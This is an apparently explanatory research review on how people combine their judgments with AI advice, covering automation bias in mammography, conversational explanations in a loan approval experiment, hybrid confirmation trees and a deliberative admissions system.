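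Campagner and colleagues call this pattern a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it. Their own counts suggest instead that people too often kept their own wrong answers. The radiologists' RSR works out at 0.91 and their RAIR at 0.16, so they kept nearly all their right answers but also most of their wrong ones. RAIR was 0.41 or lower in five of the seven studies. People who mostly stick to their first answer lose little when they are more accurate than the AI, but a great deal when the AI is more accurate.

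Changing how often people override recommendations helps only if they override the right ones. In *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs), Sele and Chugunova describe an experiment in which 292 students in Zurich predicted other people's scores on a math test with the help of recommendations. The students were less likely to adjust a recommendation when its error was large than when it was small, and they made smaller adjustments to the worst ones.

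Explanations have mostly affected one of the two ratios. Schemmer and colleagues found that they changed RAIR but had no significant effect on RSR, according to the review *Explain To Decide* (2023). In the lending example, raising RAIR from 0.75 to 0.85 would only bring the pair level with the model. Some explanations may even lower RSR. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that people shown similar past cases switched to correct advice more often than people shown a feature attribution. But they kept their own answer when the advice was wrong less often than people shown no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, a November 2026 experiment, found that explanations raised appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points overall. But people rejected wrong advice in 40.0 percent of cases without explanations and 37.7 percent with them,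 a difference that could be due to chance.

Lenders and applicants should also want more than a higher joint score. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that complementarity can be measured only once the right answers are known, so an officer can't use it to decide whom to trust on today's application. It also doesn't measure how long the pair takes or how errors fall on different groups. An officer and a model could score 82 together while wrongly refusing far more applicants from one neighborhood than from another.

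### Wrong advice on mammograms

Experienced professionals also abandon correct answers when a system contradicts them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each a standard category that helps doctors decide on the next step. For each mammogram, the radiologists saw a suggested category that appeared to come from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

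| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSR falls each time a radiologist who would have chosen the right category alone chooses the wrong one after seeing the suggestion. The table can't show how often this happened, because the radiologists never read the same images without suggestions, and some would have been wrong anyway. The researchers also made up the AI's suggestions, and 12 errors in 40 may be more than a hospital would tolerate.

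A later pilot study led by Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham includes the missing comparison, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. Ten readers examined the same mammograms first without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial system. For cancers that the system missed, the median share the readers caught fell from 71 percent to 39 percent. If they had also caught all of that 39 percent without AI, they kept about 55 percent of their correct findings (39 ÷ 71), so their RSR was at most about 0.55.

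However, the readers did not simply copy the system. When it wrongly marked a healthy breast as suspicious, they correctly cleared the patient more often than they had without it. Eye tracking showed that they looked less closely at the cancers it had failed to mark. Systems that flag only some cases may therefore draw attention away from the rest, including those a reviewer most needs to find.

Experience seems to protect people from AI errors, though how much varies. In a small study of brain scans, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI cut the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as normal from 63 percent to 23 percent. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, Dratsch suggests showing readers how confident the system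 is, teaching them how it reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. Vaccaro and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that displaying confidence will help much.

### Learning when to trust the AI

People can hardly learn when an AI is wrong if nobody tells them. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) checked how many of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis gave participants that chance. The typical study had one session with about 30 cases and no practice. Only ten papers included a condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case.

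When participants saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31. When participants got both explanations and right answers, the pair did better by 0.3, but this estimate rests on only 24 results, and the true difference could be zero. Berger, Burton and colleagues think explanations help mainly when people can check them against what turned out to be true. For example, an officer who learns that the model was wrong about several applicants with hospital stays can watch for hospital stays in later explanations.

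None of the experiments compared participants with and without feedback on the same task, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. The result still weakens the reading of the meta-analysis that people given AI advice inevitably do worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, because most participants had little opportunity to improve.

Real decisions about people often provide worse feedback than these experiments could. A lender sees repayment results only for the applicants it accepted, and only months or years later, so loan officers can find out when the model was too generous but seldom when it was too strict. The lender could narrow this gap by approving a small random sample of applicants whom the model would refuse, though some of those loans would go bad.

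### Two judgments and a tiebreaker

Some researchers doubt that people should receive AI advice at all. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes an approach called a hybrid confirmation tree, in which a person and an AI judge each case without seeing each other's answers. If they agree, that answer stands. If not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides between the two answers.

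Berger, Analytis and colleagues tested this on ten existing datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions on subjects such as skin cancer, false headlines and whether offenders would be arrested again. They took people who had judged the cases without AI and calculated what every possible pair would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people who received AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points on average. It also beat AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews, which people identified hardly better than chance, so a human tiebreaker added little.

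The two approaches differ in how they settle disagreements. People who received correct advice against their first answer adopted it in only 34 percent of cases, though they resisted wrong advice in 80 percent. Tiebreakers sided with a correct AI in 71 percent of disagreements and against a wrong one in 47 percent. They had no first answer to defend, but they also tended to make the same mistakes as the AI. Put into the lending example, these rates give:

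Advice: 60 + 20 × 0.34 + 10 × 0.80 = 74.8

Tiebreaker: 60 + 20 × 0.71 + 10 × 0.47 = 78.9

The tiebreaker recovers four correct decisions, but the total is still below the model's 80. Independent judgments can reduce the loss from combining a person with a stronger AI while still leaving some of the loss.

The tree is a form of collaboration by the definition used here, because the person and the AI each contribute a judgment. But there is no dialogue, and nobody monitors the system's outputs. A lender that used the tree would automatically have a record of officers' independent views, which a bank may need after the SCHUFA judgment. Officers would also keep practicing the whole task.

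The tree requires a second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the task. The gains were largest with strong tiebreakers, so an office could reserve its most experienced staff for that role. When the first officer and the model make the same mistake, nobody reviews the case again. The applicant also gains no new way to object, because a vote's outcome includes no reasons to dispute. The calculation doesn't account for how real tiebreakers might behave if they knew that a colleague and an AI had disagreed.

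### From earlier classifiers to the models of 2026

The meta-analysis covers experiments published before July 2023, most of which used simple systems that sort cases into categories. Much of the lending and welfare software that people now oversee, such as credit scores and the Allegheny tool, is far more like those systems than like a large language model, so the results are still largely relevant to such decisions.

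*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) gives a newer estimate for language models. It uses AI agents to find experiments on people working with generative AI, extract the results and update the totals as new papers appear. By late October 2026 it had covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers, so it doesn't show that the loss has grown since the earlier analysis. The general pattern has persisted in an almost entirely new set of studies.

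In the newer studies, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, unlike in earlier ones. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as something to test in future experiments, because the studies that provided explanations may have differed in other ways. Their analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers. Peer review takes months, so many of the experiments probably used models well behind the best of late 2026.

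Stronger models make complementarity harder to achieve when accuracy is the only goal. Suppose a newer model is right in 95 of the 100 loan cases and the officer still in 70. Both are right in 68, only the model in 27 and only the officer in 2. Even an officer who never gave up a right answer would have to accept the model's correct advice in at least 26 of those 27 cases to beat it. Together they could be right in at most 97 cases, two more than the model alone. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 trial that found a similar imbalance with GPT-4, now an old model. Doctors scored 74 percent on diagnostic reasoning without GPT-4 and 76 percent with it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

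A person can still improve a decision if they know something the model doesn't, as Allegheny's screeners did when they knew a father was in jail. Experiments that give the person and the model the same file leave people little chance to do this. A person working with a modern language model can also beat the model alone on some tasks. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people decided how much stock to order, using suggestions from a language model that had started from a standard ordering formula. They scored about 10 percent higher than the better of two alternatives, which were people using only the formula and the language model using the formula on its own.

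## Conversational explanations and the loan approval experiment

Few experiments on people and AI deciding together let people question the AI. Supporters of conversational explanations expect that people who can ask questions will understand a model better and so know when to reject its advice. Several experiments support the idea that asking questions improves understanding. In a loan approval experiment in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025), however, participants who could discuss the AI's advice with a language model gave up more correct answers than any other group when the AI was wrong.

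### Why explanation came to be seen as a dialogue

In 2020 Sweden's public employment service introduced a neural network that predicts whether a jobseeker will find work within six months and recommends what support they should get. According to Berman's doctoral thesis *What do you base that conclusion on?* (2026), caseworkers see a list of ten factors that influenced the assessment, such as the person's city and how long they have been out of work. The list doesn't show whether each factor raised or lowered the prediction, or by how much. One caseworker told interviewers that it was sometimes impossible to understand what decided the outcome when the answer was no. A feature attribution would add this information, but a caseworker might still want to know what a factor means, or why the model recommended more support for a similar person the week before.

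In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Miller drew on the social sciences to ask what people expect from an explanation. Stepin, Catala and Alonso-Moral, in *A Proof of Concept on Dialogue Games for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, summarize his answer as three properties and illustrate them with a bank client who earns 1,250 euros a month and has been refused a loan. Explanations are contrastive, because the client wants to know why the bank refused the loan instead of granting it. They are selected, because the client wants only the one or two reasons that mattered most. They are also social, because explaining is an exchange between two people. The social property is the main argument for dialogue, because the relevant contrast and reasons depend on what the client has in mind, and a system can only guess at that until the client asks.

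In 2022, Lakkaraju and colleagues interviewed people who make decisions with the help of models. The interviewees strongly preferred explanations in ordinary language that allowed follow-up questions, according to Zhang, Yang and Li's *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023). This preference is a reason to build conversational systems, but it doesn't show that they work.

Stepin and colleagues wrote rules for a conversation in which a system explains its decision. The system announces the decision, and the user can then ask why it was made, why the outcome wasn't a different one, what a term means, or what figures lie behind a vague phrase such as "too low". If an answer doesn't satisfy them, they can request another. The conversation ends when the user accepts or rejects the decision. The user can't submit a reason for the system to take into account, so the conversation can change the user's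 mind but not the system's decision. In the sample exchange, the user makes six requests and then says they trust the decision.

Berman studied how people explain judgments to each other in medical and other conversations. Speakers often leave out a premise and rely on the listener to supply it. A doctor might mention a patient's age as a reason for expecting a slow recovery without adding that older patients usually heal more slowly. Berman developed a way to generate such shortened explanations from simple statistical models, so that the conclusions they invite match the model's actual reasoning. Otherwise, a listener may supply a false premise.

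### From a question to an answer

TalkToModel (Slack et al., 2023) is one of the best-known systems for talking to a predictive model. Its developers applied it to predictions of diabetes, rearrest and loan default. It translates a user's question into one of a fixed set of operations, runs that operation on the model and puts the result into a sentence. In *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) estimated that preparing this kind of translation for a new dataset would mean processing around 40,000 phrases, and they let their users click on prepared questions instead.

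Newer systems use a large language model to translate between the user and the explanation methods. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) describes a process in which the language model works out what the user wants to know and picks a suitable method from a list. Ordinary program code then runs that method on the predictive model and the applicant's data, and the language model puts the result into words.

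Suppose the applicant with 40 points in the invented credit score asks whether a longer credit history, worth 8 points instead of 4, would have been enough. The language model selects a what-if calculation and enters 8 points for credit history. The code computes 50 + 10 + 8 − 24 = 44, and the language model replies that the applicant would still have been one point short.

Other questions call for other methods. He and colleagues matched common questions to five methods, four of which give these answers for the invented score:

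| Question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What mattered most in this decision? | Feature attribution | The missed payments (−24), then income (+10) |
| What would have to change? | Counterfactual explanation | One fewer missed payment, for a score of 52 |
| What if my credit history were worth 8 points? | What-if calculation | A score of 44, still a refusal |
| How does income affect scores in general? | Partial dependence, which averages over many applicants | Each extra point for income adds one point to the score |

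Their fifth method traced the recommendation through a decision tree, a sequence of simple tests on the applicant's data.

Because the calculation happens in code, the language model doesn't have to produce the 44 itself. It can still misread the question, choose the wrong method, or add a remark that the calculation doesn't support. The answer is also only as faithful as the method behind it. If the applicant asks whether the loan model considered their stay in hospital, the system can truthfully reply only that the loan model has no such input.

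### What people learn by asking

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know how much a good conversation could help before anyone built a system to provide one, so they used human experts. The 120 participants came from many academic disciplines and had never taken part in explainable AI research. Each saw five photographs that three image-recognition networks had all labeled identically, with heatmaps marking the parts each network had relied on. Using only the heatmaps, participants had to say which network would be most accurate on new photographs. With a photograph of a Siamese cat, for example, the best network relied on the cat's head and body, while a worse one also relied on the background.

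Half of the participants then discussed the heatmaps in a text chat with what they believed was an AI system, although a human expert was typing the replies. The other half studied the same material alone for 15 minutes, the average length of a chat. Everyone then repeated the test. Among people who saw heatmaps from a method called LIME, the share of correct choices rose from 38 to 53 percent after the chat and from 37 to 40 percent after studying alone. With Grad-CAM, whose heatmaps people found easier to use, it rose from 82 to 92 percent after the chat and fell from 81 to 79 percent after studying alone.

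Each participant answered five questions, so the LIME group's gain comes to about 0.75 more correct answers per person. The researchers also chose photographs for which the more accurate network had the more sensible-looking heatmap, to test whether people could use an explanation that contained the answer. The experiment is therefore good evidence that conversation helps people read an informative explanation, but it doesn't show that conversation protects them from a poor model whose explanation looks sensible.

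A later study by largely the same team replaced the expert with software. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, trained a language model that can also process images on conversations it had generated itself, after a second program had removed answers that it judged to be false. One removed answer had claimed that Grad-CAM has no limitations. The researchers called the result EMCEE and tested it on 60 people with the same kind of task and four explanation methods. Averaged over the methods, the share of correct choices changed as follows:

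| Group (20 people each) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chat with EMCEE | 46% | 67% |
| Chat with the same model without the extra training | 46% | 54% |
| Reading alone for 15 minutes | 45% | 47% |

Only five people in each group saw each explanation method, so the results for single methods are very uncertain. Three annotators checked 30 of EMCEE's answers and rated only about 83 percent of them factually correct, yet participants' trust in the explanations rose with all four methods.

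In both studies, the people who chatted received information that the readers didn't have, so the gain could have come from the extra information or from the chance to ask for it. Mindlin and colleagues gave two groups the same information about how a model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. One group clicked on questions and read the answers in a chat window, while the other got all the answers at once in a written report. Before and after, everyone tried to predict the model's output for a set of people without help.

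Of the 200 people recruited on the crowdsourcing site Prolific, 107 remained in the analysis after checks for attention and completeness. The groups began at about the same level, but afterward the dialogue group predicted the model's output significantly better (p = 0.004). The published test statistic implies that a randomly chosen member of the dialogue group would outscore a randomly chosen member of the report group about 65 percent of the time, a moderate advantage. However, the groups didn't differ in how well they thought they understood the model or in their confidence.

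Mindlin and colleagues also compared the 15 people in the dialogue group who improved most with the 15 who improved least. Those who improved most usually asked first which attributes mattered most, then asked what would happen if a single attribute changed. Both sets rated these what-if answers as the least useful. If people can't tell which answers teach them something, a system that only answers what they ask may leave gaps in their understanding.

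### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

Xuan and colleagues studied what happens when people look for information in an explanation that doesn't contain it. They interviewed nine people without training in machine learning about a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. The interviewees saw one explanation at a time and answered questions about an applicant called Alex. For some questions, the explanation on the screen didn't contain the answer.

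Four of the nine interviewees thought an input's negative contribution showed which way to change it. One reasoned that three inputs had counted against Alex, "so their values were low and we need to increase them". A feature attribution doesn't support that conclusion, because an input can count against an applicant by being too high. An applicant who reasoned this way might work to change their finances in the wrong direction. Seven of the nine mistakenly assumed that the inputs named in a counterfactual explanation were the ones that had mattered most to the original score.

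More information didn't reliably correct these mistakes. The interviewees next saw three explanations side by side, which together answered every question, but they often picked a favorite and read the others as confirming it. A chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation left many misreadings in place because it never pointed out that the interviewees' earlier conclusions had been unfounded.

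Explanation Navigator is a chatbot that tells people when the current explanation can't answer their question, gives the reason, and supplies an explanation that can. In an online experiment, 316 people saw either a feature attribution or a curve of how an applicant's score would change as one input varied. One group got the explanation with a short note about what it communicates. A second group could also use a chatbot that only pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and a third could use the full Navigator. Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants without the chatbot. For six of them, the right answer was "cannot tell from this explanation".

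| Correct answers | Explanation only | Chatbot states the limits | Full Navigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: questions it can answer | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Attribution: questions it can't answer | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Curve: questions it can't answer | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

People whose chatbot kept announcing limits did better on the questions that the explanation did answer, so the chatbot did more than teach them to pick "cannot tell" more often. The people who used a chatbot also spent about six minutes longer on the study, which may account for part of their gain. The experiment had no group with an ordinary question-answering chatbot, so the evidence that such a chatbot isn't enough comes only from the nine interviews.

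The four experiments provide fair evidence that conversation can improve understanding, most clearly when someone or something corrects participants' mistakes. None of them tested whether participants who understood more also made better decisions about applicants.

### The loan approval experiment

He and colleagues asked 306 people on Prolific to judge ten loan applications each. Each application listed eleven facts, such as income, loan amount and whether the applicant had a credit history. Participants first decided alone whether the applicant was creditworthy and named the three facts that had influenced them most. They then saw an AI's recommendation and could change their answer. The researchers chose the ten cases so that the AI was right in seven. In a pilot study, 20 people without AI advice got around 60 percent right.

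All five groups received the recommendation. The control group got nothing else. The second group also got a dashboard with all five explanation methods, which they could open one at a time. The third got the same methods through a scripted chat, in which they chose questions from buttons and menus. The fourth got a variant of that chat that steered them toward the facts they had named. The fifth typed questions freely to a chatbot powered by GPT-4, which called the same methods and put the results into words.

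The table gives the average results, including how often people switched to correct advice (RAIR) and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice (RSR).

| Group | Accuracy | RAIR | RSR | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 22 |
| Dashboard | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 34 |
| Scripted chat | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 52 |
| Scripted chat, steered | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 45 |
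| Language model chat | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 62 |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant (p = 0.059), and every group did worse than the AI alone, which scored 0.70. The drop in RSR was significant for all four kinds of explanation. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had first answered correctly kept their answer more than half the time if they saw only the recommendation, but about one time in nine if they discussed it with the language model. The language model group also spent almost three times as long on the study.

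The averages also make it possible to work out how each group arrived at its score. Anyone who always followed the AI would get seven right, and overrides move the total up or down from there, as in the earlier lending example:

correct decisions = 7 + right overrides − wrong overrides

People who saw only the recommendation ended up disagreeing with the AI in 2.6 cases out of ten and got 6.2 right, which works out to about 0.9 right overrides and 1.7 wrong ones. The language model group disagreed with the AI in 1.1 cases and got 6.3 right, or about 0.2 right overrides and 0.9 wrong ones. The conversation prevented about 0.8 wrong overrides per person but also about 0.7 right ones, so accuracy hardly changed.

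For a lender that wants its officers to catch the model's mistakes, the loss of correct overrides matters more than the unchanged accuracy. The AI made three mistakes in the ten cases, two of which were refusals of creditworthy applicants. On average, the control group let about 2.1 of the three stand and the language model group about 2.8. Officers who behaved like the language model group would have taken time to review the model's recommendations but accepted nearly all of them.

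Some comparisons between the groups are less certain. The scripted chat had the highest accuracy and RAIR, and He and colleagues treat its RAIR as a significant improvement over the control group. But the overall test for RAIR gave p = 0.026, which misses the stricter threshold of 0.0125 they had set because they were testing four hypotheses. The language model group kept significantly fewer correct answers than the dashboard group, but the two kinds of chat did not differ significantly in the post-hoc tests. He and colleagues also recruited the language model group later, as a follow-up outside their preregistered plan.

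### What the abstract reports and what the tests found

In their abstract, He and colleagues write that the conversational interface can improve understanding and increase trust compared with the dashboard. Their hypothesis tests don't support the claim about understanding. The groups that saw explanations didn't differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the system. On the one objective measure of understanding, the scripted chats did no better than the dashboard, and the language model group did significantly worse than all the other groups with explanations. The claim about trust has slightly more support. Participants with the dashboard or a scripted chat found the system more understandable and predictable than the control group did, but the chats didn't differ significantly from the dashboard on this either. In the body of the paper, He and colleagues are more careful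 and conclude that the first hypothesis had no support and the second only partial support.

The objective measure also has a weakness. He and colleagues compared the three facts that participants said had influenced their own decision with the facts that had influenced the model most. A participant who understood that the model relied on income, but thought this was wrong, would get a low score. The measure therefore shows how closely people's reasons matched the model's, which isn't quite the same as how well they understood the model.

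On that reading, the result for the language model group is more worrying. Its members agreed with the AI in 89 percent of their final decisions, as often as any other group, but the reasons they gave matched the AI's reasons less than any other group's did.

### Evidence for and against a person's own view

The steered version of the scripted chat tested evaluative AI, an idea Miller proposed in 2023. Miller thought that a system that recommends an answer and then defends it encourages people either to accept the answer or to ignore it. An evaluative system would instead help people weigh the options they are considering by giving evidence for and against each one. A loan officer inclined to refuse the applicant with two missed payments would see the evidence for and against refusal and weigh it personally.

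In He and colleagues' version, the chat covered the three facts that a participant had named before seeing the AI's advice. If a participant had named income, the chat offered to show how income affects the model's predictions, or told the participant how income ranked among the model's inputs. The researchers hoped that people would notice where their criteria differed from the model's and reconsider both.

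The steering made no significant difference to trust or to appropriate reliance. The steered group's RSR was 0.26, against 0.23 for the ordinary scripted chat. When people at first disagreed with the AI, the steered group's final decision was right 55 percent of the time and the ordinary chat group's 52 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. He and colleagues still consider the approach promising and suggest combining it with techniques that make people think before they see the advice.

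The experiment is a weak test of Miller's idea, though, because participants had already seen the AI's recommendation when the chat began. The chat then compared their criteria with the model's instead of collecting evidence for and against the loan. An applicant's steady income might be a good reason to lend even if the model gave it little weight, but the chat would have reported only the low weight. A fairer test would withhold the recommendation and have the system present the cases for approval and refusal equally thoroughly.

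### How explanations persuade without informing

He and colleagues think their participants had an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe that one understands how something works better than one does. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices, and people lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices in detail. Someone who has looked at five kinds of chart about a credit model may likewise feel that they know how it works and feel justified in trusting it.

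The loan experiment provides indirect evidence for this. Participants who said they understood the system better, found the explanations more useful or trusted the system more also tended to agree with the AI more often and to give up more of their correct answers. But people who are inclined to trust machines might do all of these things without any illusion, and that inclination was associated with lower RSR. He and colleagues also didn't ask participants to explain the model in detail and then rate their understanding again, which would have tested for the illusion directly.

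*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that the form of an explanation can persuade by itself. The analysis covers 283 people who judged whether university students would drop out, with advice from an AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Participants saw the advice alone or with a feature attribution, shown as colored highlighting in the data table, a bar chart, or written text. All three forms contained the same information. When the AI disagreed with a participant's first answer, the odds of switching were 6.5 times as high with the text as without an explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. Highlighting made no significant difference.

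The text hardly helped people without experience of AI to tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 76.7 percent of the cases where the AI was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3 percent of the cases where the AI was wrong and they were right. For people with experience of AI who saw the text, the figures were 51.1 and 36.9 percent, so they told good advice from bad somewhat better but missed more good advice. These figures describe small subgroups in an analysis that the researchers planned only after seeing their data, and a new experiment would have to confirm them.

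There is also a non-psychological reason to expect this. All five methods in the loan experiment describe how the AI reached its recommendation, and they can describe a wrong recommendation as fully as a right one. Participants in He and colleagues' study had only the same eleven facts as the AI, so a long conversation gave them many more details about the AI's reasoning but very little they could use to challenge it.

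The language model's fluency may have made this worse. He and colleagues suggest that better conversation makes explanations more plausible without making the advice more reliable. Their chatbot ran on GPT-4, and a current model would probably describe the charts more accurately, but the three wrong recommendations would remain because they came from a separate credit model. A chatbot could do more good by volunteering reasons for doubt, for instance that the credit model had low confidence in a case or had often been wrong about similar applicants. He and colleagues similarly recommend conversations that reveal a system's imperfections along with its strengths.

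### What crowd workers and ten cases can show

The participants in the loan experiment weren't loan officers, and more than three-quarters had no background in machine learning. Each received £4 for a task that the researchers expected to take half an hour, plus five pence for each correct decision. People in the language model group spent an hour on average, so they had a financial reason to stop asking questions and accept the advice. The researchers excluded 107 of the 352 people they recruited for the first four groups, either for failing an attention check or for giving incomplete answers.

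Spillner and colleagues found that ordinary attention checks reveal little about whether people read explanations. They hid an instruction in one explanation, telling participants to choose the answer that went against the AI's advice. Among people who had passed an ordinary attention check, 87 percent missed the instruction, and in 44.8 percent of all cases people spent less than five seconds on the advice and its explanation. The fastest answers were about as accurate as the slow ones, so these participants weren't careless about the task itself. In every case with the hidden instruction, the AI had agreed with the participant's first answer. When it disagreed, people took roughly twice as long. People seem to read an explanation when they have a reason to, so a study that averages over all cases will partly measure the effect of explanations that nobody read.

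Loan officers may be more or less susceptible to false advice than the experiment's participants. They have experience, they answer for their decisions, and they can phone an applicant to ask about a missed payment. But they also have a caseload, and few lenders would let them spend six minutes talking to a chatbot about every file. The radiologists who abandoned correct mammogram readings because of false advice show that professionals are not always immune.

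Ten cases are few for measuring how people respond to mistakes. The AI was wrong in three of them, and RSR counts only those of the three that a participant had first got right. Each person's score could therefore take only a few values, such as 0, 0.5 or 1, and scores varied widely within every group. Averages over about 60 people are more stable, and the fall from 0.57 to 0.11 is too large to attribute to this variation. But the researchers chose the number of participants to detect medium-sized effects, so the study could have missed a real improvement of a few points in accuracy, such as the scripted chat may have produced.

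Ten cases also leave little time to learn. Participants in the language model group became more confident in their final decisions over the first several cases and then less confident. He and colleagues read this as people trusting the system too much at first and then correcting themselves. If so, a study of a hundred cases might find less over-reliance than a study of ten. The longer study would also have to tell people when they were wrong, since experiments that combined explanations with feedback had better results than those with explanations alone.

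The experiment does support a comparison between interfaces. The researchers randomly assigned people to the first four groups, which saw the same cases and recommendations, so the explanations are the most likely cause of the lower RSR in the dashboard and scripted chat groups. A lender can't assume that its officers will resist bad advice just because they can question it. It is harder to say how far the result applies to applicants. An applicant who asks why the model counted two missed payments separately already knows about the hospital stay, but none of these experiments gave participants who asked questions a relevant fact that the model lacked.

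## Deliberating with an AI over graduate admissions

Participants in the loan approval experiment could question the AI for as long as they liked, but nothing they typed could change its recommendation. In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a system called Deliberative AI, whose recommendation can change, and tested it on graduate school applications. The person and the AI each state how much each fact about an applicant should count, then discuss their differences, and both can revise their views before the person decides.

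Ma and colleagues designed their system for partial disagreement. A reviewer may agree with a model about an applicant's grades but not about the recommendation letters, yet most decision tools let the reviewer only accept or reject the model's recommendation as a whole. The design borrows from research on political deliberation, in which participants are expected to give reasons for their positions and to revise those positions when they hear better reasons.

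### Weighing an applicant attribute by attribute

For privacy reasons, universities don't publish real applications, so Ma and colleagues used an existing set of 100 invented ones, modeled on published statistics about applicants to a public US university. Each application lists ten attributes: three scores from the GRE (a standardized admissions test), grade average, major, country, the rank of the undergraduate institution, and ratings of the recommendation letters, the statement of purpose and the diversity statement.

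The reviewer starts alone, using a slider to give each attribute a weight for how much it raises or lowers the applicant's chance of admission. A weight of +10 adds ten percentage points, and the program adds up the weights to give an overall chance. The AI's weights appear next to the reviewer's only after the reviewer submits theirs. The AI then points out the attributes where the two sets of weights differ most and invites the reviewer to justify a weight or question the AI's. The reviewer can also raise any other attribute, and after each round can change a weight, keep it or continue the discussion.

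### A prediction model for the facts and a language model for the talk

Ma and colleagues trained a simple linear model on 70 of the applications, and it predicted the right decision for 80 percent of the other 30. The AI's weight for each attribute comes from applying SHAP, the feature attribution method, to the model's prediction for each application.

The language model GPT-3.5 conducts the conversation and program code does the calculations, as in Explanation Navigator. If a reviewer writes that a grade average of 3.16 is only slightly below what other applicants have, the language model identifies this as a claim about how the applicant compares with the rest, and the code finds where 3.16 falls among all the applicants. The code can also calculate how the chance of admission would change with a different grade average, or how this one compares with those of applicants from top-ranked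 schools. The language model's reply has to be consistent with the calculated result, the prediction model's overall decision and the weight that model gives to grades.

Ma and colleagues collected 226 statements from 30 people who talked to an early version of the system, to find out which kinds of claim to expect. About a third rested on experience or personal belief. One participant, for instance, gave the statement of purpose a high weight because it is the only part of an application in the applicant's own words. The language model has to respond to such reasons without data, because no query can check them. In the main experiment, 15 of the 48 people who used the system complained that it relied too much on data and too little on logic.

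The data can also mislead reviewers about the model's reasoning. When a reviewer asks why grades count against an applicant, the system answers with a pattern in the training data, such as the applicant's position among the others. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns may not exactly match the model's own explanation. The reason may therefore be only plausible, even though the weight it explains is faithful to the prediction model.

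### How far an argument moves the AI

After a discussion, a formula sets the AI's new weight for the attribute:

new AI weight = [(1 − U) × AI weight + S × human weight] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the AI's uncertainty about its prediction, from 0 (certain) to 1 (wholly uncertain). S is the strength of the person's argument, also from 0 to 1. The language model scores the argument on nine criteria, including clarity, evidence, logic and whether it deals with counterarguments, and the program averages the scores to get S. The new weight therefore balances the AI's certainty against the strength of the person's argument.

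Suppose the AI gives an applicant's grades a weight of +13, the reviewer gives them −5, and the AI's uncertainty is 0.4. A fairly strong argument and a weak one then have these results:

S = 0.6: (0.6 × 13 + 0.6 × (−5)) ÷ 1.2 = +4

S = 0.2: (0.6 × 13 + 0.2 × (−5)) ÷ 0.8 = +8.5

The stronger argument lowers the AI's overall prediction by nine percentage points. A drop in the applicant's chance from 55 to 46 percent, for example, could change the AI's recommendation from acceptance to rejection.

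The share of the distance that the AI's weight moves toward the reviewer's is S ÷ (1 − U + S), which gives:

| AI's uncertainty | Weak argument (S = 0.2) | Fairly strong (S = 0.6) | Strongest possible (S = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 38% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 50% | 63% |
| 0.9 | 67% | 86% | 91% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One AI never moves more than halfway in a single update, however good the argument. That is too little if the reviewer has noticed a mistyped grade average, because the AI should then discard the old weight.

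When the AI is wholly uncertain, it adopts the reviewer's weight in full, however weak the argument. This is somewhat reasonable, since the model has no basis for a different weight. But the reviewer may also be guessing, in which case the AI returns the guess as its own opinion and the reviewer may take the agreement for confirmation.

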